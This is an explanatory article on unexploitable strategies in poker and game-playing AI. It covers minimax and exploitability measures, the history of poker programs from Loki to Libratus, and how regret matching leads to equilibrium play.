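# Unexploitable strategies in poker and game-playing AI, and unexploitability as a standard for belief

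## What makes a strategy unexploitable?

In game theory, a strategy is unexploitable if no opponent can push its average result below what a perfect player could guarantee. The idea is simplest in two-player zero-sum games, such as chess, Go and two-player poker, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. A player could publish an unexploitable strategy in full without lowering the average result it guarantees, even against an opponent who had studied it for years.

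The mathematician John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, on which all of these ideas depend, in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* (1928). Poker later became the main testing ground, because its players hide their cards and have to bluff. Programs that approximate unexploitable play have since beaten professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, as Li, Xu and colleagues recount in *OpenHoldem* (2020).

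Theories of rational belief use a similar standard. A forecaster states probabilities, someone bets at the odds those probabilities imply, and the forecaster passes if the bettor cannot profit. Both the poker player and the forecaster are judged by how they would do against the toughest opponent they could face, whether or not they understand their actual opponent.

### A bluffing game

A simplified poker game is enough to illustrate most of the theory. Two players, a bettor and a caller, have reached the end of a hand with 1 unit of money in the pot, which the winner collects. The bettor's hand is equally likely to be winning or losing, and only the bettor knows which. The bettor can check, adding no money, or bet 1 unit. After a check, both players show their cards (the showdown) and the better hand takes the pot. If the bettor bets, the caller must either fold, giving up the pot, or call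 by adding 1 unit, in which case the better hand takes all the money. A bet with the losing hand is a bluff.

Ferguson and Ferguson analyse this situation in *The Endgame in Poker* for any bet size and any chance of winning. It comes up in real games of five-card stud, such as when one player shows a 5, 6, 7 and 8 with one card face down, and the other shows a pair of kings. The first player then wins only if the hidden card is a 4 or a 9.

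The 1 unit already in the pot belongs to neither player, so their results always add up to 1 instead of 0. This doesn't change the strategy, because subtracting 0.5 from both results, as if each player had put in half the pot earlier, makes the game zero-sum.

The caller cannot tell whether the bettor has the winner or is bluffing. These two possible positions form an information set, the set of all positions that a player cannot tell apart when it must act. A strategy must prescribe the same behaviour throughout an information set, so "call only the bluffs" is not a possible strategy. In full poker, an information set groups all the positions that differ only in the opponent's private cards.

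The bettor has no reason to check with the winning hand, since a bet also wins the pot and sometimes wins an extra unit. So the bettor only has to decide whether to bluff with the losing hand, and the other player only has to decide whether to call a bet. Here is what the bettor wins on average if both players follow a fixed rule.

| | Caller always folds | Caller always calls |
|---|---|---|
| **Bettor never bluffs** | 0.5 | 1 |
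| **Bettor always bluffs** | 1 | 0.5 |

Suppose the bettor has to announce a row before the caller picks a column. The caller folds to an honest bettor and calls a habitual bluffer, so the bettor gets 0.5 either way. If the caller has to announce first, the bettor gets 1. Each player therefore does worse by half the pot when they have to announce first than when their opponent does.

A player can avoid being exploited by randomising. *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) describes mixed strategies as probability distributions over pure strategies, where a pure strategy is a complete fixed rule like the ones in the table. Suppose the bettor bluffs with a fraction b of losing hands and the caller calls with probability c.

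- Half the time the bettor holds the winner, bets, and collects the pot plus 1 more unit whenever the caller calls. The average is 1 + c.
- Half the time the bettor holds the loser. A bluff wins 1 if the caller folds and loses 1 if the caller calls, for an average of (1 − c) − c = 1 − 2c. The bettor bluffs only a fraction b of the time and otherwise gets nothing.

Weighting each case by one half gives the bettor's expected payoff:

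0.5 + 0.5c + 0.5b(1 − 2c)

The bettor's best choice of b depends on the sign of 1 − 2c. If the caller calls less than half the time, each bluff makes money, so the bettor should bluff with every losing hand. If the caller calls more than half the time, bluffs lose money, so the bettor should never bluff. Each of these choices is a best response, the strategy that earns the most against a fixed opposing strategy. At c = 1/2, every b earns the same.

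The caller wants to minimize the same expression, which becomes 0.5 + 0.5b + c(0.5 − b) after collecting the terms in c. The caller should always fold if the bettor bluffs with less than half of the losing hands, and always call if the bettor bluffs with more than half. At b = 1/2, the caller is indifferent too.

Unless b = c = 1/2, at least one player can gain by changing strategy. If the bettor never bluffs, the caller does better to fold. That makes bluffing profitable, which makes calling profitable, which makes it profitable to stop bluffing again. The pair b = c = 1/2 is the game's Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. At these values, the bettor gets 0.5 + 0.25 + 0 = 0.75, and the caller gets the remaining 0.25.

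The bettor's payoffs determine how often the caller should call, and the caller's payoffs determine how often the bettor should bluff. Ferguson and Ferguson call this the indifference principle. The bluffing rate agrees with ordinary poker arithmetic. With b = 1/2, a bettor makes one bluff for every two honest bets, so a third of all bets are bluffs. A caller who risks 1 unit to win 2 (the pot and the bet) breaks even by being right a third of the time.

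### The minimax theorem

Either player can secure the value of 0.75 no matter how the other plays. A bettor who bluffs with half the losing hands has an expected payoff of 0.5 + 0.5c + 0.25(1 − 2c) against a caller who calls with probability c. The c terms cancel, so the payoff is 0.75 whether the caller always calls, never calls, or does anything in between. Likewise, against a caller who calls half the time, the bettor's expected payoff is 0.75 at every bluffing rate.

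Von Neumann's minimax theorem extends this to every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies. Write u(x, y) for one player's expected payoff when that player uses the mixed strategy x and the opponent uses y. Then

max over x of (min over y of u(x, y)) = min over y of (max over x of u(x, y)) = v

On the left, the player commits to x and the opponent replies in the most damaging way. On the right, the opponent commits and the player replies. Committing first is never an advantage, so the left side is at most the right side in any game. In the table of pure strategies, the two sides were 0.5 and 1. When the players can mix strategies, both sides equal 0.75. The value of the game, v, is the highest expected payoff the player can guarantee whatever the opponent does.

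The worst-case opponent in this calculation knows that the bettor bluffs with half the losing hands, but can't see the bettor's card or how the coin landed on this particular hand. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, in *Approximate Exploitability* (2020), are careful to keep this restriction when they train programs to act as worst-case opponents. A program that searched using the other player's actual cards would be using information that a best response isn't allowed to use.

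The theorem covers games with hidden information as well as games like chess, and in all of them the strategies that guarantee the value are the same ones that appear in Nash equilibria. This equivalence is specific to two-player zero-sum games. Finite games with more players or shared interests also have Nash equilibria, but playing an equilibrium strategy in them may not guarantee a player the equilibrium payoff.

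Some equilibria don't require randomizing. Ferguson and Ferguson give a general solution for a pot of size p, a bet of size s and a probability P that the bettor holds the winner. When P is below (p + s)/(p + 2s), the caller should call with probability p/(p + s), and the bettor should bluff with a fraction s/(p + s) × P/(1 − P) of losing hands. The calling rate then depends only on the size of the bet relative to the pot, not on P. When P is at or above the bound, the bettor should bet every time and the caller should always fold. With p = s = 1, the bound is 2/3, and at P = 1/2 the calling and bluffing rates are both 1/2. *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* gives the same rates with a worked case. A player who appears to hold the winner a quarter of the time and bets the size of the pot should bluff on one losing hand in six, and the caller should still call half the time.

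Real poker has more than one decision per player. In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, the mathematician Harold Kuhn solved a small version of it and showed that bluffing can follow from the mathematics, without any appeal to psychology. The deck holds three cards, numbered 1 to 3. Each player puts in 1 unit and draws a card, and either may then bet 1 more. The second player has only one optimal strategy, which is to bluff a third of the time when holding the 1 after the first player has passed, call a third of the time when holding the 2 against a bet, and always bet or call with the 3. The first player has infinitely many optimal strategies. They may bet the 3 as often as they like, provided they bluff with the 1 a third as often and adjust their calls with the 2 to match.

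Kuhn's game also shows that an unexploitable strategy can lose, even on average. The game's value to the first player is −1/18 of a unit per hand, so a perfect first player loses at that rate against a perfect second player, and no other strategy does better. If the players swap seats after every hand, as they do in heads-up (two-player) matches, the value averages out to zero. That is still only an expected value, and anyone can lose a session to bad cards.

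### Putting a number on it

Most strategies fall short of the guarantee, and exploitability measures by how much. For a strategy σ, with u the player's expected payoff and v the value of the game to that player,

exploitability(σ) = v − (min over all opposing strategies τ of u(σ, τ))

Exploitability is zero for an unexploitable strategy and positive for every other strategy. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) defines the same quantity from the opponent's side, as the amount a fully rational opponent can win above the game's value.

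In the bluffing game, the best response to a caller who always calls is never to bluff. This earns the bettor 1 instead of 0.75, so the caller's exploitability is 0.25. A bettor who never bluffs does worst against a caller who always folds, winning only 0.5, so this bettor's exploitability is also 0.25. In general, a bettor's exploitability is half the distance between b and 1/2, and a caller's is half the distance between c and 1/2. A bettor who bluffs with 40% of losing hands therefore gives up at most 0.05.

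A related measure, NashConv, applies to a pair of strategies. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), a report on a software library for research on games, defines it as the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response. When the honest bettor plays the caller who always calls, the bettor is already playing a best response and gains nothing by switching. The caller could gain 0.5 by starting to fold, which would cut the bettor's result from 1 to 0.5, so NashConv is 0.5. The two strategies' exploitabilities, 0.25 each, also add up to 0.5. In a two-player zero-sum game, this sum always equals NashConv, because the current pair's payoffs cancel out when the two gains are added.

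That cancellation is useful in practice. Exploitability as defined above requires the value of the game, and finding the value is in general as hard as finding an optimal strategy. Timbers and colleagues point out that NashConv avoids the problem: in a zero-sum game, one can add up what a best response earns against each of the two strategies, and the unknown values disappear. (In the bluffing game that gives 1 + 0.5, less the pot of 1.)

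Papers use the term "exploitability" inconsistently. The OpenSpiel report and *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) use it for NashConv divided by two, which is an average over both players. Others apply it to a single strategy, as this section does. The two definitions can give the same number or quite different ones, so a reader who compares figures from two papers has to check whether each is a sum, an average or one player's share.

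Poker researchers usually state these quantities in thousandths of a big blind per hand, written mbb/g (some papers write mbb/h). In heads-up Texas hold'em, both players make forced bets before seeing any cards. One puts in the big blind, and the other puts in a small blind of about half that. Each player gets two private cards. Four rounds of betting follow, with five shared cards dealt face up along the way, and in each round a player can fold, call (or check, if there is nothing to match) or raise. In limit games the rules fix the size of a bet, while in no-limit games a player can bet all their chips. Li and colleagues describe the research standard for no-limit: a big blind of $100 and $20,000 in chips for each player at the start of each hand. One mbb is then ten cents, and a player who wins 50 mbb/g is ahead by five big blinds after a hundred hands.

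Always folding is a useful reference point. A player who folds every hand loses half a big blind from one seat and a whole one from the other, an average of 750 mbb/g. Timbers and colleagues list this strategy with a NashConv of 1.50 big blinds. In the same table, always calling has a NashConv of 2.33 and choosing actions at random has one of 8.80.

### What the guarantee leaves out

An unexploitable strategy does not maximise winnings. Against a caller who always calls, a bettor who never bluffs would earn 1, while the equilibrium bettor earns 0.75. The difference of 0.25 is the caller's entire exploitability. To win any of it, the equilibrium bettor would have to bluff less, and a caller who noticed could then exploit that change.

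The guarantee also doesn't require knowing anything about the opponent. The equilibrium bettor averages 0.75 whether the caller is a champion or a program that always makes the same choice, because the calculation that produced b = 1/2 used only the pot, the bet size and the odds of holding the winning hand.

Equilibrium play does profit from some errors, though. If the bettor in the bluffing game timidly checks winning hands, a caller at c = 1/2 keeps 0.5 of the pot on average instead of 0.25, without changing strategy. This is because checking a winning hand against this caller earns the bettor less than betting it, whereas bluffing and not bluffing earn the same. In *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models*, Ferguson and Ferguson call a strategy a mistake if some optimal strategy of the opponent earns more than the value of the game against it. By that definition, no calling rate in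 the bluffing game is a mistake, not even 100%, because the bettor's only optimal strategy earns 0.75 against all of them.

An experiment with Leduc hold'em, a poker game with a six-card deck, shows how little equilibrium play can earn against flawed opponents. In *StratFormer* (2026), Caen, Winands and Soemers built twelve such opponents by distorting the probabilities of a near-exact equilibrium strategy, but only at decisions where the equilibrium mixes between actions. These opponents were badly exploitable, by 0.15 to 1.26 big blinds per hand, yet the equilibrium strategy averaged about zero against them (between −0.047 and +0.041 big blinds per hand). The indifference principle predicts this result, because every action the equilibrium mixes between earns the same against an equilibrium opponent. A player who distorts the mixture therefore loses nothing until the other player deviates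 from equilibrium to exploit it.

People and programs with messier flaws do lose to equilibrium play, but by less than they would lose to a best response. Timbers and colleagues trained a Leduc player by ordinary reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards). It lost 0.72 units per game to a near-equilibrium strategy. Against a best response it would have lost about 2.4 units per game, averaged over the two seats (a NashConv of 4.78), which is more than three times as much.

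Some unexploitable strategies gain more than others from an opponent's mistakes. In a poker model by the mathematician Émile Borel, each player gets a random number between 0 and 1 as a hand, and the first player must bet or fold. With a bet the size of the pot, the second player should call with any hand above 1/2, and the first player should bet every hand above 1/2 and bluff with half of those below. The guarantee is the same whichever half the first player chooses. But if the second player calls too loosely, say with a hand of 0.4, a bluff with 0.45 wins the showdown and a bluff with 0.1 loses. Ferguson and Ferguson therefore recommend bluffing with the hands between 1/4 and 1/2.

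Finally, exploitability is a poor measure of skill. By the hold'em figures above, always folding is less exploitable than playing at random. Timbers and colleagues give an example from chess, in which a strong player has one hidden weakness that an opponent can always reach with clever play. That player is maximally exploitable, and so is one who resigns on the first move, even though the first is clearly better at chess.

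### The counterpart for belief

A player who tries to beat a particular opponent must start with some guesses about how that opponent might play. If none of them is right, more evidence may only make the player confident in the least bad guess. Reasoners in general have this problem. The assumption that the true process is among the hypotheses a learner considers is called realizability. If it holds, a reasoner who gives the true process some initial weight, however small, and updates by Bayes' rule will eventually predict about as well as someone who knew the truth from the start. Without realizability, this guarantee no longer holds.

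Suppose a forecaster assumes that every toss of a coin is independent and has the same unknown chance of heads, but the results strictly alternate between heads and tails. Half the results are heads, so the forecaster settles on 50% for every toss. More data won't help, because the forecaster never considers the possibility that the results alternate. A bettor who has spotted the pattern can pay 0.5 for a ticket worth 1 on every toss, for as long as the forecaster keeps selling.

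The world is usually more complicated than any list of hypotheses a reasoner could write down, so realizability is a strong assumption. Some theories of rational belief therefore require only that nobody can profit by betting against the reasoner, without guaranteeing that the reasoner will find the truth. The bettor in the poker game gets roughly this protection by bluffing half the time.

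## Why did poker programs turn from reading opponents to approximating equilibrium?

The first strong programs for Texas hold'em tried to work out how their opponents played. A research group at the University of Alberta built them in the late 1990s, when an equilibrium for the full game seemed too hard to compute. In *Opponent Modeling in Poker*, Billings, Papp and colleagues (1998) also doubted that finding one would produce a world-class player. They argued that a "maximizing" player, which adjusts to its opponent's mistakes, wins more than an "optimal" player, which ignores them. Five years later, the same group built a program that did not model its opponents.

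### Loki and Poki

The group's first program, Loki, played limit hold'em at tables of up to ten. For each opponent, it kept a list of every two-card hand that player might hold. Suppose Loki has the ace of diamonds and the queen of clubs, and the first three shared cards (the flop) are the 3 of hearts, the 4 of clubs and the jack of hearts. An opponent could have any of 1,081 hands. Loki's hand beats 628 of them, ties with 9 and loses to 444. If all the hands were equally likely, Loki would be ahead 58.5% of the time, counting each tie as half a win.

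They aren't equally likely, because players tend to fold bad hands and raise with good ones. Loki therefore gave each hand a weight and adjusted the weights whenever the opponent acted. For example, a queen and ten of spades is promising before the flop but fits badly with these three cards. If the opponent usually bet only with a decent hand, a bet on this flop made Loki cut the weight of queen-ten from 0.90 to about 0.01.

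To judge how strong a hand each opponent needed to call or raise, Loki counted how often they folded, called or raised, depending on the betting round and how much they had to pay to stay in. This gave 36 categories, some of which almost never came up. Until the program had 20 observations of a situation, it mixed its counts with preset defaults (Papp 1998).

In one test, a copy of Loki that modelled its opponents played 100,000 hands against nine copies of a basic version. It finished about $5,000 ahead at a table where the smaller bet was $2, or roughly 25 mbb/g. This was a favourable test, since the nine opponents never changed their play. Earlier versions of Loki had started well against people online, until some opponents spotted patterns and adjusted. The modelling versions also won online, but the results varied too much to show whether they were better than the old program.

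Loki's successor, Poki, used learning techniques to build statistical models of each opponent. In *The Challenge of Poker* (2002), Billings, Davidson and colleagues described its play as reasonably strong but short of world class. In *Improved Opponent Modeling in Poker*, Davidson, Billings and colleagues still called opponent modelling a central component of their system.

Billings (2006) explained in *Algorithms and Assessment in Computer Poker* that Poki was too predictable, although tens of millions of games had shown that it was better than the average human player. It rarely bluffed or disguised a strong hand by playing it slowly, so opponents could infer its cards from its bets. Making it bluff more would have helped against perceptive opponents but lost money against typical ones. Deception matters more in heads-up play, where Billings could beat Poki by more than 800 mbb/g, compared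 with the 750 mbb/g it would have lost by folding every hand.

### PsOpti against Vexbot

Equilibrium play would fix this predictability, but heads-up limit hold'em was too large for the standard method, linear programming. That method could handle games with somewhat more than a million positions, and heads-up limit hold'em has more than a quintillion (10^18).

The designers of PsOpti (2003) shrank the game by sorting hands into a few "buckets" of similar strength and treating all hands in a bucket as the same. Even then they couldn't solve all four betting rounds together, so they solved a model of the first three rounds, used it to estimate which hands each player would still hold after the first round, and fed those estimates into separate models of the last three rounds.

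PsOpti beat every earlier program and did well against average human players. Its 7,030-hand match against Gautam Rao, a world-class player, was statistically inconclusive. Rao's results improved sharply when he became less aggressive halfway through, although Billings later analyzed the match and attributed much of that improvement to luck.

But PsOpti only roughly approximated an equilibrium, and its separate models didn't fit together well. After heavy raising in the first round, it would often fold to one small bet on the flop, even when the pot held seven times the cost of calling. Billings studied its play for thousands of hands and eventually beat it at more than ten times the rate of any other human. He thought he could teach another expert the method in a few sentences. PsOpti never changed its strategy, so the method would keep working.

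Researchers working on opponent modelling responded with Vexbot (2004). For each action it could take, Vexbot searched the possible future cards and bets and weighted each outcome by how likely it was against that particular opponent. For a call with one shared card to come, for instance, there were 46 possible cards and 19 possible betting sequences after each, making 874 cases.

Vexbot beat a version of PsOpti with a tactic that nobody had programmed into it. It raised aggressively on the flop, losing about 32 mbb/g but making its hands look strong. It then gained about 70 mbb/g by bluffing in the last round, where PsOpti folded too often. Billings estimates its overall edge at 31 mbb/g. These figures come from DIVAT, which removes much of the luck by comparing the players' bets with a standard way of betting the same cards.

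This was evidence for the modelling approach, but Vexbot had hundreds of thousands of hands to learn from and an opponent that never adapted. It found the last-round weakness early but took about 80,000 hands to learn that it needed fewer of the costly raises on the flop.

### What a modeller can't see

No human professional would play 80,000 hands without adjusting, and a shorter match provides little information. Johanson (2016), in *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies*, puts the standard deviation of the result of one hand of heads-up limit hold'em between strong players at about 5,000 mbb. After 10,000 hands, the average result still has a standard error of 50 mbb/g, which is more than Vexbot's edge over PsOpti. A model also has to learn what the opponent does in particular situations, and a situation that arises every 50 hands will come up only about ten times in a 500-hand match.

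Even then, the program may not find out what the opponent had. Players don't have to show their cards after a fold, so a successful bluff looks like a good hand. The hands that reach a showdown are a biased sample because they exclude those that someone folded. Loki did not use showdowns. The missing cards also make it hard for a program to judge its own play during a match. In Johanson's thesis, a version of DIVAT that used the raw winnings whenever a player folded gave estimates that were off by 56 to 144 mbb/g on average, even when it assessed the strategy that had actually played the hands.

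Opponents can also mislead a model on purpose. Billings and his co-authors noted in 1998 that a strong player may start a session conservatively and take advantage of that reputation later, though they hadn't yet studied opponents who vary their strategy. A model that averages over past hands adjusts slowly to such a change, and one that quickly discards old hands has even less data.

Even an honest, consistent opponent can fall outside the model, which is the realizability problem again. Loki's designers assumed that people bet according to the program's own measure of hand strength, but acknowledged that real opponents might use a different one. After another hundred hands, Loki could better estimate an opponent's threshold on its own measure, but it still wouldn't detect that the opponent was using a different measure.

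An equilibrium program avoids all these problems because its designers can compute its strategy from the rules before the match. Its main weakness is that the strategy only approximates equilibrium, but they can improve the approximation with better algorithms and more computing power, without data from the opponent. This is probably the main reason researchers turned to approximating equilibrium.

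Zinkevich, Bowling and Burch (2007), in *A New Algorithm for Generating Equilibria in Massive Zero-Sum Games*, solved a simplified hold'em with all four betting rounds together, which removed the awkward joins in PsOpti's strategy. Their strategy was within about 10 mbb/g of optimal in the simplified game. It lost about 65 mbb/g against a worst-case opponent that could distinguish more hands and use the full betting rules. An opponent in real hold'em could make still finer distinctions, so neither number measures the strategy's exploitability there.

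### Polaris plays the professionals

Alberta's next program, Polaris, used counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a new algorithm for approximating equilibria. In 2007 it played four matches of 500 hands against two professionals, Phil Laak and Ali Eslami. Each match took place in two rooms at once, with the same cards but the seats reversed, so that any good cards Polaris got in one room went to a human in the other. This "duplicate" format cut the standard deviation from about 5,000 mbb to 1,800. Polaris won one match, drew one and lost two.

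Polaris's only win came from a "tilted" strategy, computed as if winning a hand paid a bonus, which made it more aggressive. Laak and Eslami found this strategy much harder to play against than the equilibrium strategy, even though the equilibrium strategy used a card abstraction four times as large. Polaris lost another match in which it switched between strategies.

For the 2008 rematch, the Alberta group gave Polaris one near-equilibrium strategy and four others skewed in different ways. During play, Polaris estimated how well each would have done against the opponent's recent behaviour and switched to the most promising one. This modest form of opponent modelling takes far less data than building a counter-strategy from scratch, because the program only has to choose among five ready-made strategies.

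Polaris won three of the six matches, lost two and drew one against a team of heads-up specialists. Johanson calls it the first time a program beat professionals in a meaningful poker match. The raw result is weak evidence, though, because Polaris won by an average of 32.5 mbb/g over 3,000 pairs of hands, and the standard error is about 33 at the usual standard deviation.

Johanson, who worked on Polaris himself, later reanalysed both events with a method that also considers the other cards Polaris could have held while betting the same way. By this measure, Polaris was ahead in all four matches of 2007, and significantly ahead in three. In 2008 it was significantly ahead in three of the five matches he could analyse. If he is right, Polaris was already the better player in 2007 and lost because of bad luck.

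### Two ways to pick a winner

Programs also played each other in the Annual Computer Poker Competition, which ran from 2006 to 2018. It came to use two scoring rules. Under "total bankroll", the program that won the most money overall came first. Under "instant run-off", the organisers removed the program with the worst total, recalculated the totals without its matches, and repeated this until one program was left.

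Zinkevich and his co-authors reprint results from the 2006 competition that show why the choice matters. Applying both calculations to the four programs gives these averages, in mbb/g:

| | All opponents | Without Teddy |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean | 394 | 387 |
| BluffBot | 95 | 238 |
| Monash-BPP | −27 | −625 |
| Teddy | −462 | removed |

Monash-BPP lost heavily to two opponents but nearly broke even overall because it won 1,168 mbb/g from Teddy. BluffBot lost to Teddy but did much better against the rest. Total winnings and a run-off give the same order here. If Monash-BPP had won another 400 mbb/g from Teddy, it would have passed BluffBot on total winnings but still finished behind it in a run-off.

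The total bankroll and run-off rules produced different rankings in the 2013 heads-up limit events. Marv won the most money but only tied for third in the run-off, which Neo Poker Bot won without finishing in the top three on money. Programs can raise their total bankroll by exploiting weak opponents, but the run-off depends more on results against strong ones. Some teams, including Alberta's, entered different versions for the two rules.

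Equilibrium methods did well anyway. By Johanson's count, 13 of the 18 top-three finishers across all events in 2013 used CFR and abstractions derived from his group's techniques, as did 10 of 18 in 2014.

### Where the modellers were right

The equilibrium programs took longer to succeed at no-limit poker. In 2015, four professionals played 80,000 hands against Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, and won 732,713 chips with a big blind of 100, or about 92 mbb/g. Their margin fell just short of statistical significance at the 95% level. Claudico sometimes bet a tenth of the pot or ten times the pot, and Doug Polk, one of the professionals, mocked it for betting 19,000 to win 700. Its successor, Libratus, beat a team of professionals in 2017.

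In 2006, Billings wondered whether even a perfect equilibrium strategy would win at a worthwhile rate against top players. He expected it to win slowly, perhaps too slowly to cover the casino's fee on each pot. The later victories suggest that professionals make enough mistakes for a near-equilibrium program to beat them without studying their play. So the Alberta group was wrong in 1998 to think opponent modelling was essential for world-class play, at least with two players.

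However, they were right about weak opponents. The Leduc experiments by Caen and colleagues showed that equilibrium play can win little from badly flawed players, and winning more still requires learning how the opponent plays. In 2006, Billings suggested a compromise in which a program starts with an equilibrium strategy while it observes an unknown opponent, and departs from that strategy only after finding a weakness to exploit.

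Language models have revived the idea of learning from human play. PokerGPT, for example, fine-tunes a language model on millions of recorded hands, which takes much less computing power than CFR. This training doesn't directly minimise exploitability, and a good win rate wouldn't show that the program was hard to exploit. PsOpti beat every program before it, but Billings could still explain in a few sentences how to beat it.

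## Why does minimising regret lead to unexploitable play?

Programs usually approximate equilibrium by playing against themselves. After each round, a learning rule compares what each side earned with what it could have earned by playing differently, and adjusts the strategies. The rule needs no model of the opponent, yet when two such learners play a two-player zero-sum game for long enough, their average strategies become almost impossible to exploit.

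### Regret

Suppose a player plays the same game for T rounds, using the mixed strategy x_t in round t against the opponent's y_t. The player's external regret is how much more the best single fixed strategy would have earned against the same opposing play:

R_T = max over x of Σ u(x, y_t) − Σ u(x_t, y_t)

A learning rule is no-regret if its average regret, R_T/T, shrinks to zero (or below) against every sequence of opposing moves, even one chosen by an opponent who knows the rule.

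Having no regret is a modest target. If an opponent at rock-paper-scissors cycles through the three moves, every fixed strategy breaks even, so a learner can have no regret without detecting the cycle. Regret also treats the opponent's moves as fixed. Against an opponent who retaliates, a strategy that looks better in hindsight might have done worse if the learner had played it.

Still, the most obvious learning rule, fictitious play, can fail to minimise regret. Each player assumes that the opponent draws moves from a fixed distribution, estimates it from past frequencies and plays a best response. *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, 2012) gives an example with two players who want to choose the same option, L or R. If both choose L, the first player earns 1 and the second earns √2. If both choose R, these payoffs are swapped, and if they choose differently,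 neither earns anything. Players who start with different choices always switch at the same time, so they never match and always earn zero. The better of the two fixed options would have earned each player an average of at least 0.58 per round. This is another realizability failure, because neither player's model allows for an opponent who is also learning.

James Hannan proved in 1957 that no-regret rules exist. Another such rule follows from a theorem in Blackwell's *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (1956). Blackwell considered a player who receives a list of numbers in each round instead of a single payoff, and worked out when the player can force the average list towards a target region whatever the opponent does. If the list contains the regret for each action and the target is the region where no regret is positive, a strategy that forces the average towards the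 target is a no-regret rule.

### Regret matching

In 2000, Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, used Blackwell's theorem to derive a very simple rule, now called regret matching. For each action a, the player keeps a running total R(a) of how much more that action would have earned than the strategies actually played. In the next round, the player chooses each action with probability

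p(a) = R⁺(a) / Σ R⁺(b)

where R⁺ is the total if it is positive and zero otherwise, and the sum runs over all actions b. If no total is positive, any choice will do.

Here are three rounds of rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Each triple lists rock, paper and scissors in that order.

| Round | Learner's strategy | Opponent's move | Learner's expected payoff | New regrets | Running totals |
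|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | rock | 0 | 0, +1, −1 | 0, 1, −1 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | scissors | −1 | +2, 0, +1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | paper | −2/3 | −1/3, +2/3, +5/3 | 5/3, 5/3, 5/3 |

Suppose the learner starts with the uniform strategy and the opponent plays rock. The learner breaks even on average. Paper would have won and scissors would have lost, so the regrets for rock, paper and scissors are 0, +1 and −1. Only paper has a positive total, so the learner plays paper next and loses to the opponent's scissors. Rock would have earned 2 more than paper did, and scissors would have earned 1 more. The totals become 2, 1 and 0, and the learner next plays rock with probability 2/3 and paper with probability 1/3.

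After the third round, all three totals are equal and the learner plays uniformly again, with an expected total loss of 1.67 units. If the opponent repeats the same three moves, the learner loses only another 0.56 units, because the larger totals make its strategy shift less after each round and leave the opponent less to exploit. Average regret per round falls from 0.56 after three rounds to 0.37 after six.

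Round 3 shows why average regret keeps falling. Multiplying each action's new regret by its total before the round and adding the results gives 2 × (−1/3) + 1 × 2/3 + 0 × 5/3 = 0. If negative totals count as zero, this sum is zero whatever the opponent plays, because the learner's strategy is proportional to the totals and a strategy has no regret relative to itself. The new regrets are therefore at right angles to the totals, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared length of the list of positive totals grows each round by no more than the squared length of the new regrets. The length itself then grows at most like √T, so dividing it by T gives a value that approaches zero as T grows.

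Gibson (2013), in *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, gives the bound as

R_T/T ≤ Δ√n / √T

where n is the number of actions and Δ is the difference between the largest and smallest payoffs. For rock-paper-scissors, this is 2√3/√T, so it takes 120,000 rounds to guarantee an average regret of 0.01. Actual regret is often much lower. After six rounds the bound is 1.41, compared with 0.37 in the example.

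### From regret to exploitability

Suppose two players play a zero-sum game for T rounds. Let u be the first player's payoff, so the second player's is −u. Let x̄ and ȳ be their average strategies over the T rounds, and ū the first player's average payoff.

A fixed strategy x earns the same on average against the sequence y_1, ..., y_T as it does against their average ȳ, because expected payoffs are linear in the opponent's probabilities. The first player's average regret is therefore

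r₁ = max over x of u(x, ȳ) − ū

The second player wants u to be small, so the same reasoning gives

r₂ = ū − min over y of u(x̄, y)

Adding the two cancels ū:

r₁ + r₂ = max over x of u(x, ȳ) − min over y of u(x̄, y)

The right-hand side is the NashConv of x̄ and ȳ, which in a two-player zero-sum game is the sum of their exploitabilities. So the two average strategies' total exploitability equals the sum of the players' average regrets.

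Exploitability can't be negative, so neither average strategy can be more exploitable than r₁ + r₂. *Solving Games with Functional Regret Estimation* (Waugh, Morrill and colleagues, 2015) states the usual version of the result, which is that if neither player's average regret exceeds ε, the average strategies form a 2ε-Nash equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, neither player could gain more than 2ε by switching strategies.

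The argument also gives another proof of the minimax theorem. The gap between the two sides of von Neumann's formula is at most the right-hand side of the third equation. Two no-regret learners can make that bound arbitrarily small, so the gap must be zero.

Both players need low regret for this to work. Suppose a no-regret learner plays someone who always chooses rock. The learner soon plays almost nothing but paper and has almost no regret, but always playing paper has an exploitability of 1, the maximum. The equation still holds, because the opponent lost 1 per round when scissors would have won 1. That regret of 2 equals the combined exploitability of "always paper" and "always rock". Designers avoid this problem in self-play by having both sides use a no-regret rule.

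A single no-regret learner does get a weaker guarantee against an arbitrary opponent. Some fixed strategy always earns at least v against ȳ, so the learner's average payoff is at least v − r₁. Over a long match, the learner secures almost the full value of the game without computing an equilibrium. But the guarantee covers only the match as a whole. An opponent who predicted the learner's strategy could still win any given round, as when the learner in the example played paper for certain.

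### The average and the current strategy

The proof says nothing about the strategies the players are using at the end. In the bluffing game, imagine that the players repeat these four rounds forever:

| Bettor | Caller | Bettor's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Never bluffs | Always calls | 1 |
| Never bluffs | Always folds | 0.5 |
| Always bluffs | Always folds | 1 |
| Always bluffs | Always calls | 0.5 |

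Each change is a best response by the player who was doing badly. Over a full cycle, the bettor bluffs half the time and the caller calls half the time, which is the equilibrium. The average payoff is 0.75 and neither player has any regret. But in every round, each player's strategy has an exploitability of 0.25, so a program that kept only its latest strategy would be exploitable.

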